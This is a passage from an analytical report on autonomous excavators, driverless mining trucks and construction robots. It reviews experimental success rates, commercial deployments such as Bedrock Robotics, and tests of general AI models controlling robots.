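In training, the controller earned 20 points for lifting a rock securely and small amounts for partial progress, such as 0.075 for having the rock in the bucket. It lost half a point for failing and a little for jerky movements. The simulator calculated the soil's resistance with the earthmoving equation and varied the soil between attempts. It also added random delays of up to 1.2 seconds to imitate slow hydraulics.

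Training began with a rock in soft soil, right in front of the bucket. The task became harder each time the controller succeeded in 80% of its last 1,000 attempts. The controller trained for the equivalent of about eight years.

The controller developed a separate method for each kind of soil without being programmed to. In soft soil the bucket went straight in, while in hard soil it dragged about 40% farther along the surface. The researchers then tested the controller on a real 12-ton excavator and had a human operator do the same tasks.

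| Rock and soil | Robot in simulation | Real robot | Human operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rock, soft soil | 96% | 90% | 90% |
| Large rock, soft soil | 97% | 80% | 90% |
| Small rock, hard soil | 94% | 50% | 80% |
| Large rock, hard soil | 88% | 60% | 70% |
| Overall | 94% | 70% | 83% |

The overall gap between the robot and the operator is smaller than the gap between simulation and reality. The robot made 40 attempts, ten in each condition. If the operator made the same number, the difference between 70% and 83% is only five rocks and could easily be due to chance. The operator also had only about 300 hours of experience, less than eight weeks of full-time work, so an expert might have done much better.

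The fall from 94% to 70% is stronger evidence, because the researchers can explain much of it. Most failures happened because the robot lost sight of the rock. The bucket hid small rocks from the robot, while the operator remembered where they were. The scanner also detected only the exposed part of a half-buried rock. In soft soil, the bucket sometimes filled with earth before the rock was safely inside, which the simulator didn't model.

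A controller that digs soil well can still be bad at picking up rocks. When Grütter and colleagues tested ETH's earlier soil-digging controller in their simulator, it collected 86% of small rocks in soft soil, scooping them up with the earth, but none of the large rocks in hard soil.

### Better soil models and their cost

A simulator should model soil forces at least roughly. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025) describes an earlier controller that often failed in the real world because its simulator left them out. The paper also notes that moving controllers from simulation to ordinary construction machines was still rare.

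The earthmoving equation can supply those forces with little computation. In *Autonomous loading of ore piles with Load-Haul-Dump machines using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Salas, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2024) used it to train controllers for underground mine loaders, which have to fill the bucket without spinning their wheels or getting stuck in the pile. But the equation describes a blade in continuous soil, so it can't show a buried object coming loose, sliding sideways or slowly emerging as the earth around it collapses.

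*Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues, 2026) simulated the soil as separate particles instead. This is more realistic but very slow. The hardest setting, with objects buried under clusters of soil, needed about 20 times as much computation per action as a setting with no soil particles. Training only on the hardest setting produced a success rate of roughly 20% after a week.

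They solved this by starting with an object on bare ground and adding soil only as the controller improved. After three days of training, the controller succeeded more than 90% of the time. Its job was simpler than the boulder controller's because it chose only four numbers: the two coordinates of the digging point, the depth, and the length of the drag. Fixed rules turned those numbers into a bucket path.

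On a real 12-ton excavator, the trained controller removed I-shaped and L-shaped steel objects without human help, again succeeding more than 90% of the time. Randomly varying the soil, the camera and the objects during training was essential, since a controller trained without most of that variation succeeded less than 20% of the time.

But the robot took about 230 seconds to remove an object, compared with about 100 for a licensed operator with more than a year of professional experience. It observes the ground only when the bucket is up, so it can't detect an object falling out partway through a stroke. To compensate, it moves the bucket very carefully, so each dig takes around 40 seconds. People made more digs, but each took much less time.

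Kadokawa and colleagues also combined the controller with a trench-digging program. The excavator dug a trench 10 metres long, 3 metres wide and 1 metre deep, removing buried objects as it found them. This looks close to real construction work, but the ground was flat and the robot started removing an object only once part of it was visible. Removing scrap steel is also easier than digging near a gas pipe, because it doesn't matter if the bucket hits the steel.

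### Longer runs and continuous digging

*AES* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2021) describes a loading system from the Chinese technology company Baidu. In one of the oldest of these experiments, and the longest run, a 6.5-ton excavator loaded material at a waste-recycling plant for 24 hours with no human intervention. It completed 145 cycles an hour and moved up to 36.25 cubic metres an hour.

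That is about 3,480 cycles in a row. If the run was typical, we can be 95% confident that the system needed help less than once every 1,160 cycles or so. That reliability is impressive for an early system, and roughly what a machine would need to finish an eight-hour shift with at most one stoppage.

The conditions were favourable, however. The excavator sat beside a pile and scooped loose waste, which has little of the cohesion that makes hard ground difficult to cut. It didn't have to move around a site or dig to a design. The work did include wet and dry material, dust and darkness, but the researchers hadn't considered snow or ice.

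In a separate test, the Baidu system and a human operator loaded uniform soil into a truck. The robot took 25.0 seconds per cycle and the operator 23.6. The robot lost time mainly in swinging the full bucket to the truck, which took it 8.5 seconds against the operator's 6.2. But it filled the bucket to 105% of its rated capacity, while the operator averaged 86%. If they used the same bucket, the robot moved about 15% more soil per hour. Zhao, Long and colleagues describe the two as closely equivalent, which seems sensible because a different operator might have filled the bucket better.

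The September 2026 experiment by Zhao, Pan and colleagues was far smaller. They used a scaled-down hydraulic excavator, one type of soil and three runs of five scoops, about ten and a half minutes of work altogether. The machine stayed in one place and needed no help. The experiment tested a new method and shows little about endurance.

The researchers used reinforcement learning in simulation to train the movements through the air. For the digging, they used imitation learning, in which software learns to copy recorded examples, in this case 104 scoops by professionals. The software uses a camera image and the arm's position to predict the next 20 joystick commands, carries out ten of them, and then repeats the process with a new image and position.

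The robot collected 6.52 kg per scoop by copying people, compared with 2.68 kg using a fixed digging motion. In the three continuous runs, copying people averaged 6.32 kg per scoop, and the loads didn't shrink as the pile changed shape.

The professionals averaged 6.95 kg per scoop and took 32 seconds, while the robot took between 39 and 47. Overall, the robot moved soil at about 69% of the professionals' rate. That figure slightly understates the robot's speed because its times include starting up and finishing.

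### How much skill depends on sitting in the cab

An operator in a cab feels the machine tilt and shake, hears the engine strain, and can lean over to look into the hole. Remote operators lose much of that information, so their results are a guide to how well a robot could dig without it.

The professionals in the September 2026 experiment operated the small excavator by remote control. One of the system's developers did the same and averaged 5.15 kg and 45 seconds per scoop. The professionals moved soil nearly twice as fast, so a large part of an operator's skill evidently carries over to remote control. The size of their advantage is less certain, because their figures cover only the scoops that the researchers accepted as training examples.

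Wagner and colleagues point out that when a bucket or blade moves more slowly than it should, or strays from its path, the error gives information about the soil. An operator can see such errors without feeling any force. Grütter and colleagues found that their operator judged the soil almost entirely by sight, watching how it deformed and how the bucket progressed. The robot relied on force measurements, yet it did worse in hard soil.

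None of this measures what an operator loses by leaving the cab. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same operators on the same full-sized machine in the same soil, first from the cab and then from a remote station. A small pile-loading machine may also be unusually easy to drive remotely, since there is no risk of tipping over and little to see outside the camera's view.

*Wheel Loader Scooping Controller Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares a small robot loader with a person driving it by remote control. If people dig worse from outside the cab, comparisons like this make robots look better than they are. The joystick motors that Jud and colleagues fitted to HEAP can push back against the operator's hand in proportion to the force in the arm. A similar device in a remote station could restore some of the feel that operators lose outside the cab.

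### What researchers have compared with professionals

The table compares the main experiments. The human operators differed in experience. One had about 300 hours and another had more than a year on the job, but the researchers don't specify how much experience others had.

| Experiment | Machine and material | Length of test | Human comparison | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2020 | 6.5-ton excavator, loose industrial waste | 24 hours | One operator in a separate loading test: 6% faster, with emptier buckets | None |
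| Terenzi and Hutter, 2023 | 12-ton excavator, ground at a test field | 4 hours 25 minutes | Cycle time from another study: 30 seconds against 32 | Not reported |
| Grütter and colleagues, 2025 | 12-ton excavator, rocks in soft and hard soil | 40 attempts | Operator with about 300 hours' experience: 83% success against 70% | A user marked each rock on the camera image |
| Kadokawa and colleagues, 2026 | 12-ton excavator, steel objects in open ground | About 230 seconds per object | Licensed operator: 100 seconds per object | None |
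| Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026 | Scaled-down excavator, one soil | 15 scoops | Professionals by remote control: 6.95 kg per scoop against 6.32 kg | None |

Robots come closest to matching people at scooping loose material from a pile. The gap there in both speed and load is small enough that a robot, which doesn't tire, could make up for it by working longer. The evidence on hard ground and buried objects is more limited, and it shows robots clearly behind in either success or speed.

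Short tests also reveal little about rare failures. Fifteen scoops without a problem are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 18%, which would mean well over a hundred failures in a 960-cycle shift. Only the Baidu run was long enough to rule out a rate that high, and it involved one machine at one plant.

None of the five experiments compared a robot with a professional over a whole shift on a working construction site. They didn't test what a robot does when a truck parks badly, a pipe isn't where the drawing shows it, or a labourer has to climb into the trench. They measured the robot's digging, but not how much of a professional's daily work someone else would still have to do.

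## What have driverless machines done in mines and on construction sites?

Driverless haul trucks have carried ore commercially since 2008, and surface mines worldwide now have more than 5,000 of them. Digging is much less automated. At many mines with driverless trucks, a person still loads them, often by remote control. Excavators with no one in the cab are still rare on construction sites.

### The first driverless trucks

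Komatsu, a Japanese maker of heavy machinery, began testing driverless trucks in 2005 at a copper mine run by Codelco, Chile's state mining company. It began commercial service with Codelco in January 2008, which Komatsu's *Autonomous Haulage System* describes as a world first. Codelco's Gabriela Mistral mine then became the first with no drivers in any of its haul trucks. According to International Mining's *AHS longevity in action* (2023), the mine's 20 trucks had moved a billion tonnes of ore by 2023. Driverless haulage has therefore long been reliable, since that total is roughly 30 full loads per truck every day for 15 years.

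The mining company Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in 2008 in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia. By early 2018, it had more than 80 of them there, about a fifth of its fleet of almost 400. In 2017, driverless trucks moved about a quarter of the material at the company's Pilbara mines. This suggests that each one did more work on average than a truck with a driver, although the driverless trucks may have been larger or had shorter routes.

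Few other companies used the trucks at that point. Komatsu had just over 100 in service at the end of 2017, ten years after the launch, in six mines across Australia, Chile and Canada. Growth was faster after that. Komatsu (2026) reports that its 1,000th driverless truck, which carries 290 tonnes, went to a gold mine in Nevada in April 2026. By then, its customers' driverless trucks had moved 11.5 billion tonnes in total, up from 1.5 billion at the end of 2017.

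Mines can convert existing trucks to run without drivers instead of buying new ones. At Roy Hill, another Australian iron-ore mine, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to the owner and its supplier Epiroc (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). Retrofit kits therefore have a solid record on haul trucks, though they are new on excavators.

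### Do driverless trucks move more than trucks with drivers?

Rio Tinto estimated that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours (29 full days) more in 2017 than a conventional one, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per unit. Driverless trucks probably gain much of that time by not stopping for meals and shift changes.

*Automation and AI Technology in Surface Mining* (2023), a survey from the University of Sydney, gives similar figures for Rio Tinto: its driverless fleet outperformed its trucks with drivers by 14%, and costs were 13% lower. Komatsu also claims a saving of more than 15%. These figures agree, but they aren't independent, because most of Komatsu's driverless trucks in service at the time belonged to Rio Tinto.

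The results from China are less favorable. The state-owned mining group CHN Energy ran 461 driverless trucks at 12 coal mines, and they were 87.3% as efficient as trucks with drivers, according to Sxcoal's *CHN Energy accelerates AGV-carried coal transport at open-pit mines*. At one of the group's subsidiaries, five large driverless trucks were as efficient as trucks with drivers, and at another, 18 were 115% as efficient. The director of the Yimin mine, which put 100 electric driverless trucks to work in May 2025, told China Daily that each was 120% as efficient as a truck with a driver.

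The group-wide figure deserves more weight than the director's claim, because it covers far more trucks and a company has little reason to publish a disappointing number unless it's true. But it may be consistent with Rio Tinto's results. If CHN Energy was measuring work per hour, and a truck with a driver runs 5,000 hours a year, then an extra 700 hours is 14% more time. A driverless truck that did 87.3% as much work per hour for 14% more hours would do about as much in a year as a truck with a driver (0.873 × 1.14 = 0.995).

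None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. Companies choose which mines to automate, and they probably start with the ones where driverless trucks will do well.

### What made driverless haulage possible

Haul trucks repeat a few routes on private roads. Rio Tinto's trucks follow GPS courses that the company sets in advance, and a central controller tracks the position, speed and direction of every vehicle. A truck therefore doesn't need cameras to detect another truck approaching a junction, because the other truck has already transmitted its position.

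Mines also changed their sites to suit the trucks. Freeport-McMoRan converted 33 trucks at its Bagdad copper mine in Arizona to run without drivers, and all were running by August 2025. The company also widened roads, built a command centre, upgraded its communications network and set up an isolated zone for the driverless trucks, according to the trade journalist Charles Pitts. During the changeover, seven trucks with drivers worked in a separate area.

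Javier Ruiz-del-Solar, a mining automation researcher at the University of Chile, notes in *The Road to the Mine of the Future* (2025) that human operators still remotely monitor all the automated trucks, loaders and drills working in mines. He also worked on the ore-loading controllers that Salas and colleagues trained in simulation.

Codelco and Rio Tinto were both running driverless trucks in 2008, long before today's general AI models existed. Engineers made the problem easier by controlling the roads and keeping people away from them. The early success of driverless haulage is therefore poor evidence about what better AI will do for heavy machines, though it shows that a machine can be automated without a breakthrough in general AI.

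Some newer systems depend less on separation. CiDi, a Chinese maker of driverless-truck software, says that 56 of its trucks shared a coal mine in north-west China with roughly 500 vehicles driven by people. *Autonomous mining's next challenge* quotes CiDi's chief executive, Albert Hu, as saying that mining software has to make good decisions for the whole fleet, such as where each truck queues and how to get past one that has broken down. If mixed traffic works as well as CiDi suggests, it would remove one of the main differences between a mine and a building site, although a labourer on foot is still much harder to avoid than a vehicle that can report its position.

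### How many there are now

The research firm GlobalData counts driverless haul trucks at surface mines. S&P Global (2023) published GlobalData's figures for May 2023, and Mining Technology published those for July 2024 and July 2025. The latest count, for July 2026, is in GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

| Date | World | China | Rest of the world |
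|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Nearly 1,600 | Not given | Not given |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

Almost all of the growth has come from China's coal mines, so the world total doesn't show that driverless haulage is taking off everywhere. In the year to July 2026, China added 1,753 trucks and all other countries together added 99. The fleet outside China grew by 15% in the first of those two years and by 6% in the second.

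Government policy is part of the reason. Hu told Cooper that the Chinese government sets targets for how much of a region's mining should use driverless technology by a given year. Better software may have helped too, but we can't tell how much from the counts.

The counts are also imprecise. The 2026 count includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", which may still have drivers. GlobalData's figure for Australia fell from 975 in May 2023 to 927 in July 2024, probably because of a change in the counting rather than mines abandoning the technology. Some of China's increase could be trucks that were already there but that GlobalData had not counted before.

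Chinese sources give higher totals. *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining* quotes an official of the national coal association, who says that the country's open-pit coal mines had over 4,000 driverless vehicles in 2025, up from 88 five years earlier. That is more than GlobalData found in Chinese mines of every kind in mid-2026. CiDi says it had shipped over 1,900 trucks by the end of June 2026, and its competitor EACON claims to have delivered more than 3,000, according to Skillings. Those two suppliers' figures add up to over 4,900 trucks, though some went abroad and others may not be in use.

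Counting trucks also leaves out their size. A 110-tonne hydrogen truck at a CHN Energy subsidiary counts the same as one of Komatsu's 290-tonne machines.

Despite these problems, the count has grown much faster than GlobalData expected. In 2025, Mining Technology reported GlobalData's forecast that the world total would reach close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. If the definition stayed the same, the total passed that level by July 2026, more than four years early.

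Driverless machines are still a small minority in mining. Mining Technology puts them at about 4.2% of all trucks, surface drills and underground loaders, and at well over 10% of haul trucks in Australia. Both figures include machines that are ready for automation but not yet automated.

### Why people still load the trucks

At the Heidaigou coal mine in Inner Mongolia, 17 haul trucks drive themselves around the pit. The 700-tonne shovel still has an operator, Fu Qiang, who works it by joystick from a control room after ten years in dusty cabs. *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations* (Li, Yuan and Zhu, 2025) describes the mine as an example of where the Chinese coal industry is going. According to Hu, remote digging combined with driverless haulage is the most popular of CiDi's current options.

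The same division exists inside a single machine underground. A load-haul-dump machine is a low loader that scoops up broken rock, carries it along a tunnel and tips it out. Ruiz-del-Solar reports that the standard commercial version hauls and dumps by itself but needs a remote operator to fill the bucket. Everything else is the same for all three tasks, including the tunnel, the sensors and the software supplier.

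One explanation is that filling the bucket is harder. According to Ruiz-del-Solar, the forces between bucket and rock are difficult to model, damp material sticks together, and the pile may contain boulders. As of early 2025, nobody sold a system that could load these machines automatically in block-caving mines, where miners undercut a mass of ore and let it collapse under its own weight. This fits the experiments with robot excavators, which did well on loose piles and worse on hard ground and rocks.

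But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because robots have loaded trucks in demonstrations for decades. NREC's *Autonomous Loading System* describes an excavator from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University that located the truck with laser scanners, chose where to dig and dump, stopped for obstacles, and changed its plan when the soil settled. Between 2004 and 2006, Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, and its partners produced technical reports on automating mining shovels.

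CSIRO's *Shovel Loading Automation* calls traffic management around shovels an unsolved problem. CSIRO proposed dividing the ground around the shovel into three zones. The shovel ignores trucks in the outer zone, starts directing them in the middle one, and tracks them with its own sensors once they are close enough to load. CSIRO demonstrated the traffic system on a one-seventh-scale shovel and truck. Today's driverless trucks exchange position data with the excavator in real time, so companies have since solved at least part of the problem.

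Mines also have less to gain from automating the shovel than the trucks. Suppose one shovel fills five trucks and the mine needs four crews to run around the clock. Driverless trucks then replace 20 drivers, while a driverless shovel replaces four operators. If the shovel stalls, all five trucks have to wait. Remote control has also already moved the operator away from dust and danger, which was a major reason to automate.

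The underground loaders may not clearly show how hard the work is to automate, for the same reason. If a loader spends most of its time driving itself along a tunnel, one remote operator could fill the buckets of several loaders in turn, and automating the filling too would save only a fraction of a person per machine.

If mines use people to operate shovels because digging is hard, better AI should bring driverless shovels sooner. If they use people because one operator costs little compared with everything that depends on the shovel, better AI would help only once it was nearly as dependable as a good operator. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

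There is also a commercial obstacle. Ruiz-del-Solar points out that machines from different manufacturers lack common standards, and that contracts often forbid anyone but the manufacturer from modifying the equipment. A laboratory that wrote an excellent digging program might therefore be unable to install it on a mine's machines.

Manufacturers treat driverless digging as a future product. Caterpillar's *SCALABLE SOLUTIONS FROM THE LEADER IN MINING AUTOMATION* offers mines a fleet of haul trucks that run with no human intervention, but describes automation of the complete process, including digging and loading, as "in the future".

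### Exceptions in mines

Drills are the clearest example of a driverless machine that works against rock. Open-pit mines increasingly use autonomous drills to make the holes for explosives, which has reportedly improved safety and lowered costs. Drilling is easier than digging with a shovel in one important way, because the drill stands still and pushes along a single line, following a hole pattern that engineers planned in advance.

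The LaRonde Zone 5 gold mine in Quebec has gone further with automation than most underground mines. It began using autonomous loaders and trucks in 2018 and now has 6 loaders and 19 trucks, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Eight years underground* (2026). Nobody may be underground while they are working. The mine blasts rock twice a day from Monday to Thursday, which keeps people out for about four hours a day. The machines can work during those hours, which adds about 16 hours of production a week, and they can also work from Friday to Sunday with nobody below ground.

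A mine can run with nobody underground while an operator fills the buckets from the surface. LaRonde's experience is better evidence for the value of removing people than for automatic digging, because most of the benefit would remain even if a person controlled every scoop.

Keeping people and machines apart also reduces the time machines can work. In the block-caving mines that Ruiz-del-Solar describes, workers must regularly enter to free stuck rock or break up large pieces, and every autonomous loader stops while they are there. In a simulated mine, these interruptions took up 24% of operating time. Boundaries that moved with the workers and machines cut the loss to between 5% and 7%. Such a system would be even more useful on a construction site, where the work moves all the time, but these results come from a simulation.

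Potash mining may be an exception, where the digging itself is automated. The fertiliser company Nutrien says it mined 35% of its potash ore "using automation" in 2024, according to AusIMM, a professional body for mining. Potash mines typically use boring machines that grind forward through a soft, even layer, which is much more predictable than scooping from a pile of broken rock. "Using automation" could also include machines that a person controls remotely for part of the time.

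Ruiz-del-Solar reports a list of 59 kinds of operation in a typical block-caving mine, sorted by the most advanced method in use anywhere in the world. The list covers more than the best-known jobs, so it helps show how far automation has spread.

| Type of work | Manual | Remote operation | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the mine | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Producing ore | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Support and maintenance | 12 | 1 | 0 |

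The five autonomous production jobs are hauling by loader, truck, train and conveyor belt, and dumping by loader. All five move or tip rock that has already been broken and, in most cases, loaded. The sixth autonomous job is ventilation, so none of the six involves digging.

The top row is the most informative for construction because preparing a mine is essentially construction work: cutting tunnels, supporting them and installing equipment. Although this work happens on private ground, under a single owner who has already paid for control rooms and communications, 27 of its 30 operations are still manual. This suggests that controlling the site isn't enough to make varied work easy to automate. The list counts kinds of work rather than hours or tonnes, so it is weak evidence of how many jobs machines have replaced.

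### Bedrock Robotics

Bedrock came out of secrecy in July 2025 with $80 million from investors. Its founders and much of its early team had worked at Waymo. That year, its excavators ran autonomously under human supervision on the 130-acre factory site in Arizona.

ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* reports that people drove the trucks, stopped beside an excavator and waited while it filled them from a pile of already loose material. The excavators weighed from 20 to 80 tons, so the software had to control machines of very different sizes. Experienced operators helped train the software, and the contractor, Sundt, liked that it could combine the habits of several people.

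Eric Cylwik, Sundt's director of innovation, called the job "super routine", the same task 12 hours a day, seven days a week.

One excavator with a three-cubic-yard bucket that empties every 30 seconds moves 360 cubic yards an hour, so it could move the 65,000 cubic yards in about 180 hours, or 15 twelve-hour shifts. Waiting for trucks might double that. The volume weighs around 90,000 tonnes, which the driverless trucks at Gabriela Mistral haul in about half a day. The work showed that the system could be productive on a real site, but there was too little of it to show how the system performs over a year.

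Bedrock raised another $270 million in February 2026. In August, after about a year of supervised testing, it announced that excavators were working in Texas and Nevada with nobody in the cab. Oitzman lists three projects: a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, an earthwork job of several million cubic yards in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a job of 1.2 million cubic yards with Zachry Construction. Those volumes are project totals, not the amount Bedrock's machines have dug.

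Bedrock has disclosed that its excavators work only in conditions it has approved and stop if the system detects a fault. Boris Sofman, the chief executive, told Construction Dive that the company planned to expand to "broader operational hours, such as night-time", which implies that the machines mostly worked by day. Driverless trucks in mines get much of their advantage from working around the clock.

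The August announcement left out the figures that matter most for judging the machines:

- how many excavators were working with empty cabs, and for how many hours
- how often they got stuck and called for help
- how often a person took control, and for how long
- how much they dug per hour compared with a good operator on the same job

Bedrock's statement that its first machines were approaching human productivity therefore remains a company claim. The missing numbers on how much human help the machines need are especially important. A contractor saves nine operators if one person can look after ten excavators, but an excavator that needs someone watching it all day is closer to a remotely operated machine.

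Taking the operator out of the cab is still a bigger step than the volume suggests. During supervised work, an operator can correct a mistake before anyone notices it. With nobody in the cab, the machine has to detect that something is wrong and stop. Peterson, the chief technology officer, says the excavators already have to react to water trucks driving up to them, which driverless trucks in a strictly isolated mine zone would never meet unexpectedly.

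Bedrock next aims to win more customers, take on work that needs more finesse, and run groups of machines together, such as an excavator, a bulldozer, a truck and a grader. Mining companies have been building up to similar groups of machines for nearly 20 years, on sites that change much less than construction sites do.

### Other machines on construction sites

Built Robotics, another San Francisco company, reached construction sites before Bedrock. ENR reports that Bechtel, one of the largest American contractors, used Built's excavators to dig trenches on solar farms in Texas. A trench across an empty field is easier to dig than one in a street because the route is straight, few people are around, and there are usually no old pipes to hit.

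Built later turned much of its attention from digging to pile driving, and in 2023 it launched a robot that drives the steel posts that hold up solar panels. A large solar farm needs thousands of nearly identical posts, so the software can repeat one task all day. Built already had a working robot excavator, so its shift to more repetitive work is mild evidence that general excavation was a difficult business at the time.

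Other robots have worked on solar farms for similar reasons. At a site in western New York, small driverless loaders made by Moog delivered panels to the crews just before they needed them. Large and remote sites are the construction sites most like mines, and according to ENR they have become good places to test autonomous machines because skilled operators are scarce there and cost more.

The same is true of large dams. In Japan, the contractor Kajima has built the Naruse Dam using automated dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers to carry in material, spread it in layers and compact it. This is the best exception for bulldozers, and it's construction rather than mining. But on a dam, the same machines repeat the same work on one closed site for years, which makes it worthwhile for a contractor to set up the site around them.

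Gravis Robotics, which grew out of ETH Zurich's work on robot excavators, raised $200 million on the same day that Bedrock announced its machines with no one in the cab. Construction Dive reports that the money came from the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. The funding suggests that investors expect robot excavators to become a large business, but it doesn't show how well the machines dig.

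On smaller jobs, people would have to move and set up the machine more often than in any of these projects. Ruiz-del-Solar compares mining robots to a robot vacuum cleaner, which cleans by itself but needs someone to open the doors, carry it upstairs and empty it. When a company automates a job in a mine, people still have to inspect the area, bring in the machine, set it up, supply it, check the result and take it away again. A haul truck that stays in one pit for ten years rarely needs most of this work, but an excavator that spends three days on each site needs it about twice a week.

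Quarries could be a bridge between mining and construction, since they are smaller than most big mines and supply building materials. As in mines, automation there is starting with trucks. Mining Technology reports that Heidelberg Materials, a large producer of cement and crushed stone, has agreed to put software from the company Pronto on more than 100 trucks worldwide over three years.

The table lists the main deployments, with the companies' own figures for scale except in the worldwide count.

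| Task | Setting | Year | Degree of autonomy | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauling | Gabriela Mistral copper mine, Chile | From 2008 | Driverless | 20 trucks, a billion tonnes by 2023 |
| Hauling | Rio Tinto's iron-ore mines, Australia | Early 2018 | Driverless | More than 80 trucks, a billion tonnes |
| Hauling | Surface mines worldwide | July 2026 | Driverless, or ready for it | 5,684 trucks, 3,843 of them in China |
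| Loading trucks | Heidaigou coal mine, China | 2025 | Remote operation | A 700-tonne shovel, alongside 17 driverless trucks |
| Loading and hauling | LaRonde Zone 5 gold mine, Canada | 2018 to 2026 | Nobody underground | 6 loaders and 19 trucks |
| Trenching | Solar farms, Texas | By 2025 | Autonomous, level of supervision not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Loading trucks | Factory site, Arizona | 2025 | Supervised autonomy | 65,000 cubic yards |
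| Rough excavation | Construction sites, Texas and Nevada | August 2026 | Driverless | Three named projects, output not disclosed |

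## Do better general AI models make better machine operators?

General AI models already help engineers build robot excavators, but there is little evidence that each improvement in chatbots produces a similar improvement in digging. Using AI forecasts to predict driverless excavators depends on that connection. Binder's claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also run a robot assumes that the general model works the controls itself. It could instead plan and supervise while a smaller, faster program moves the joints. Or engineers could use it only during development, to write code, build simulators and design training schemes faster.

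### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed 14 robot tasks for Epoch AI and found that robots were much better at moving around than at handling things. All three navigation tasks (carrying a person through a building, delivering food and working underwater) had reached at least pilot use. Of the 11 handling tasks, only picking and placing varied items in a warehouse was in full commercial use. Three more worked reasonably well in laboratories, and the other seven were further behind.

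Navigation tolerates larger errors than manipulation does. A robot can be 10 cm off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass, where it also has to control the force of contact. This fits the pattern in mines, where trucks drive themselves while people still operate many of the shovels. Digging falls between the two. A bucket that enters a pile 10 cm from its target usually still fills, but the forces on it are large and hard to predict.

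Few of the demonstrations showed transfer, which Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck. A warehouse robot can work without transfer because the owner can arrange the building around it. They don't think this approach works on construction sites, which are unstructured and constantly changing. They describe the robots used there as mostly specialised machines for single steps such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that robots struggle in unstructured places, with self-driving vehicles as the exception.

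Bedrock took people out of its cabs six months after the Epoch review, so some construction sites are evidently orderly enough for machines to work with no one in the cab. But Bedrock's machines work only in conditions the company has approved, which makes them weak evidence of transfer.

The review also suggests that robots may not need better general AI to be useful. Robots in commercial use were doing simpler tasks that purpose-built systems already did well. Companies were using robot foundation models mainly for harder tasks, which the robots couldn't yet do reliably.

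### A general model at the controls

In direct control, a general model receives a camera image and some sensor readings, issues a movement command, checks the result and repeats. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested this with models from several companies. In one test, each model made 200 attempts at kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on a stove, using a simulated robot arm. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of its attempts, and many models never succeeded.

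Part of the problem was working out where things were. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it was given a cursor that it could move over the image to identify objects and get their distances. An excavator with a retrofit kit has lidar and GPS, so it could supply this kind of information continuously. A general model might therefore do better in an excavator than the kitchen results suggest, although the simulated arm never had to push through anything like clay.

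Response time is a harder limit. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands a second. Without extended reasoning, the general models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulated legged robots while each model computed its next command.

An excavator tolerates slow commands better than a legged robot because it doesn't fall over when nobody touches the levers. But at one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, a bucket moving at half a metre a second travels 1.25 to 2.5 metres between commands, which could be most of a digging stroke. If digging needed, say, five commands a second, general models would have to become 12 to 25 times faster, compared with roughly 200 to 400 times faster for the legged robot. With high reasoning settings, a typical command took even longer, at 15 to 60 seconds, or between half a dig cycle and two.

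Smaller models built for robots don't have this problem. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes one that runs 32 times a second on a single consumer graphics card.

General models also learn mostly from text, pictures and video, which don't record force. This may matter less than roboticists once expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges recalls thinking that a robot would need force sensing to put a key in a lock. Robots from Physical Intelligence did it using cameras alone, after people had demonstrated the task hundreds of times by remote control. Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these challenges at about 52%, so the robots were not dependable.

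A lack of force data probably won't stop a general model from digging either, since the human operator in ETH's boulder experiment judged the soil almost entirely by sight. But a camera can't show a layer of clay below the surface until the bucket is in it.

Errors also do far more harm on a building site than in a simulator. When Berman and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to steer a real four-legged robot, the model misjudged a small bin as out of the way, walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, detected its target reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door. The researchers had to step in both times, and a 20-ton excavator making the same mistakes could kill someone.

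In some simple control tests, such as balancing a pendulum, most newer Claude models did no better than older ones on the first attempt and outperformed them only after failing a few times. This is also a concern for excavation, where one failed attempt could rupture a gas main.

Even so, Claude models' scores on a combined measure covering most of the tests rose from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, without special training in robotics. This is good evidence that general progress carries over to robots to some extent, but much weaker evidence about excavators, because the tests didn't include heavy machines.

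### Planning while another program moves the joints

Slow responses matter less if the general model only chooses what to do next and a specialised controller carries it out. Berman and colleagues tested this arrangement in the same simulated kitchen by pairing each general model with MolmoAct, a robot foundation model that proposes movements from camera images and an instruction. The general model could accept, change or replace each proposal.

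The general models succeeded far more often when paired with MolmoAct than alone, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct by itself. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode MolmoAct's good proposals too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, the strongest general models completed some attempts.

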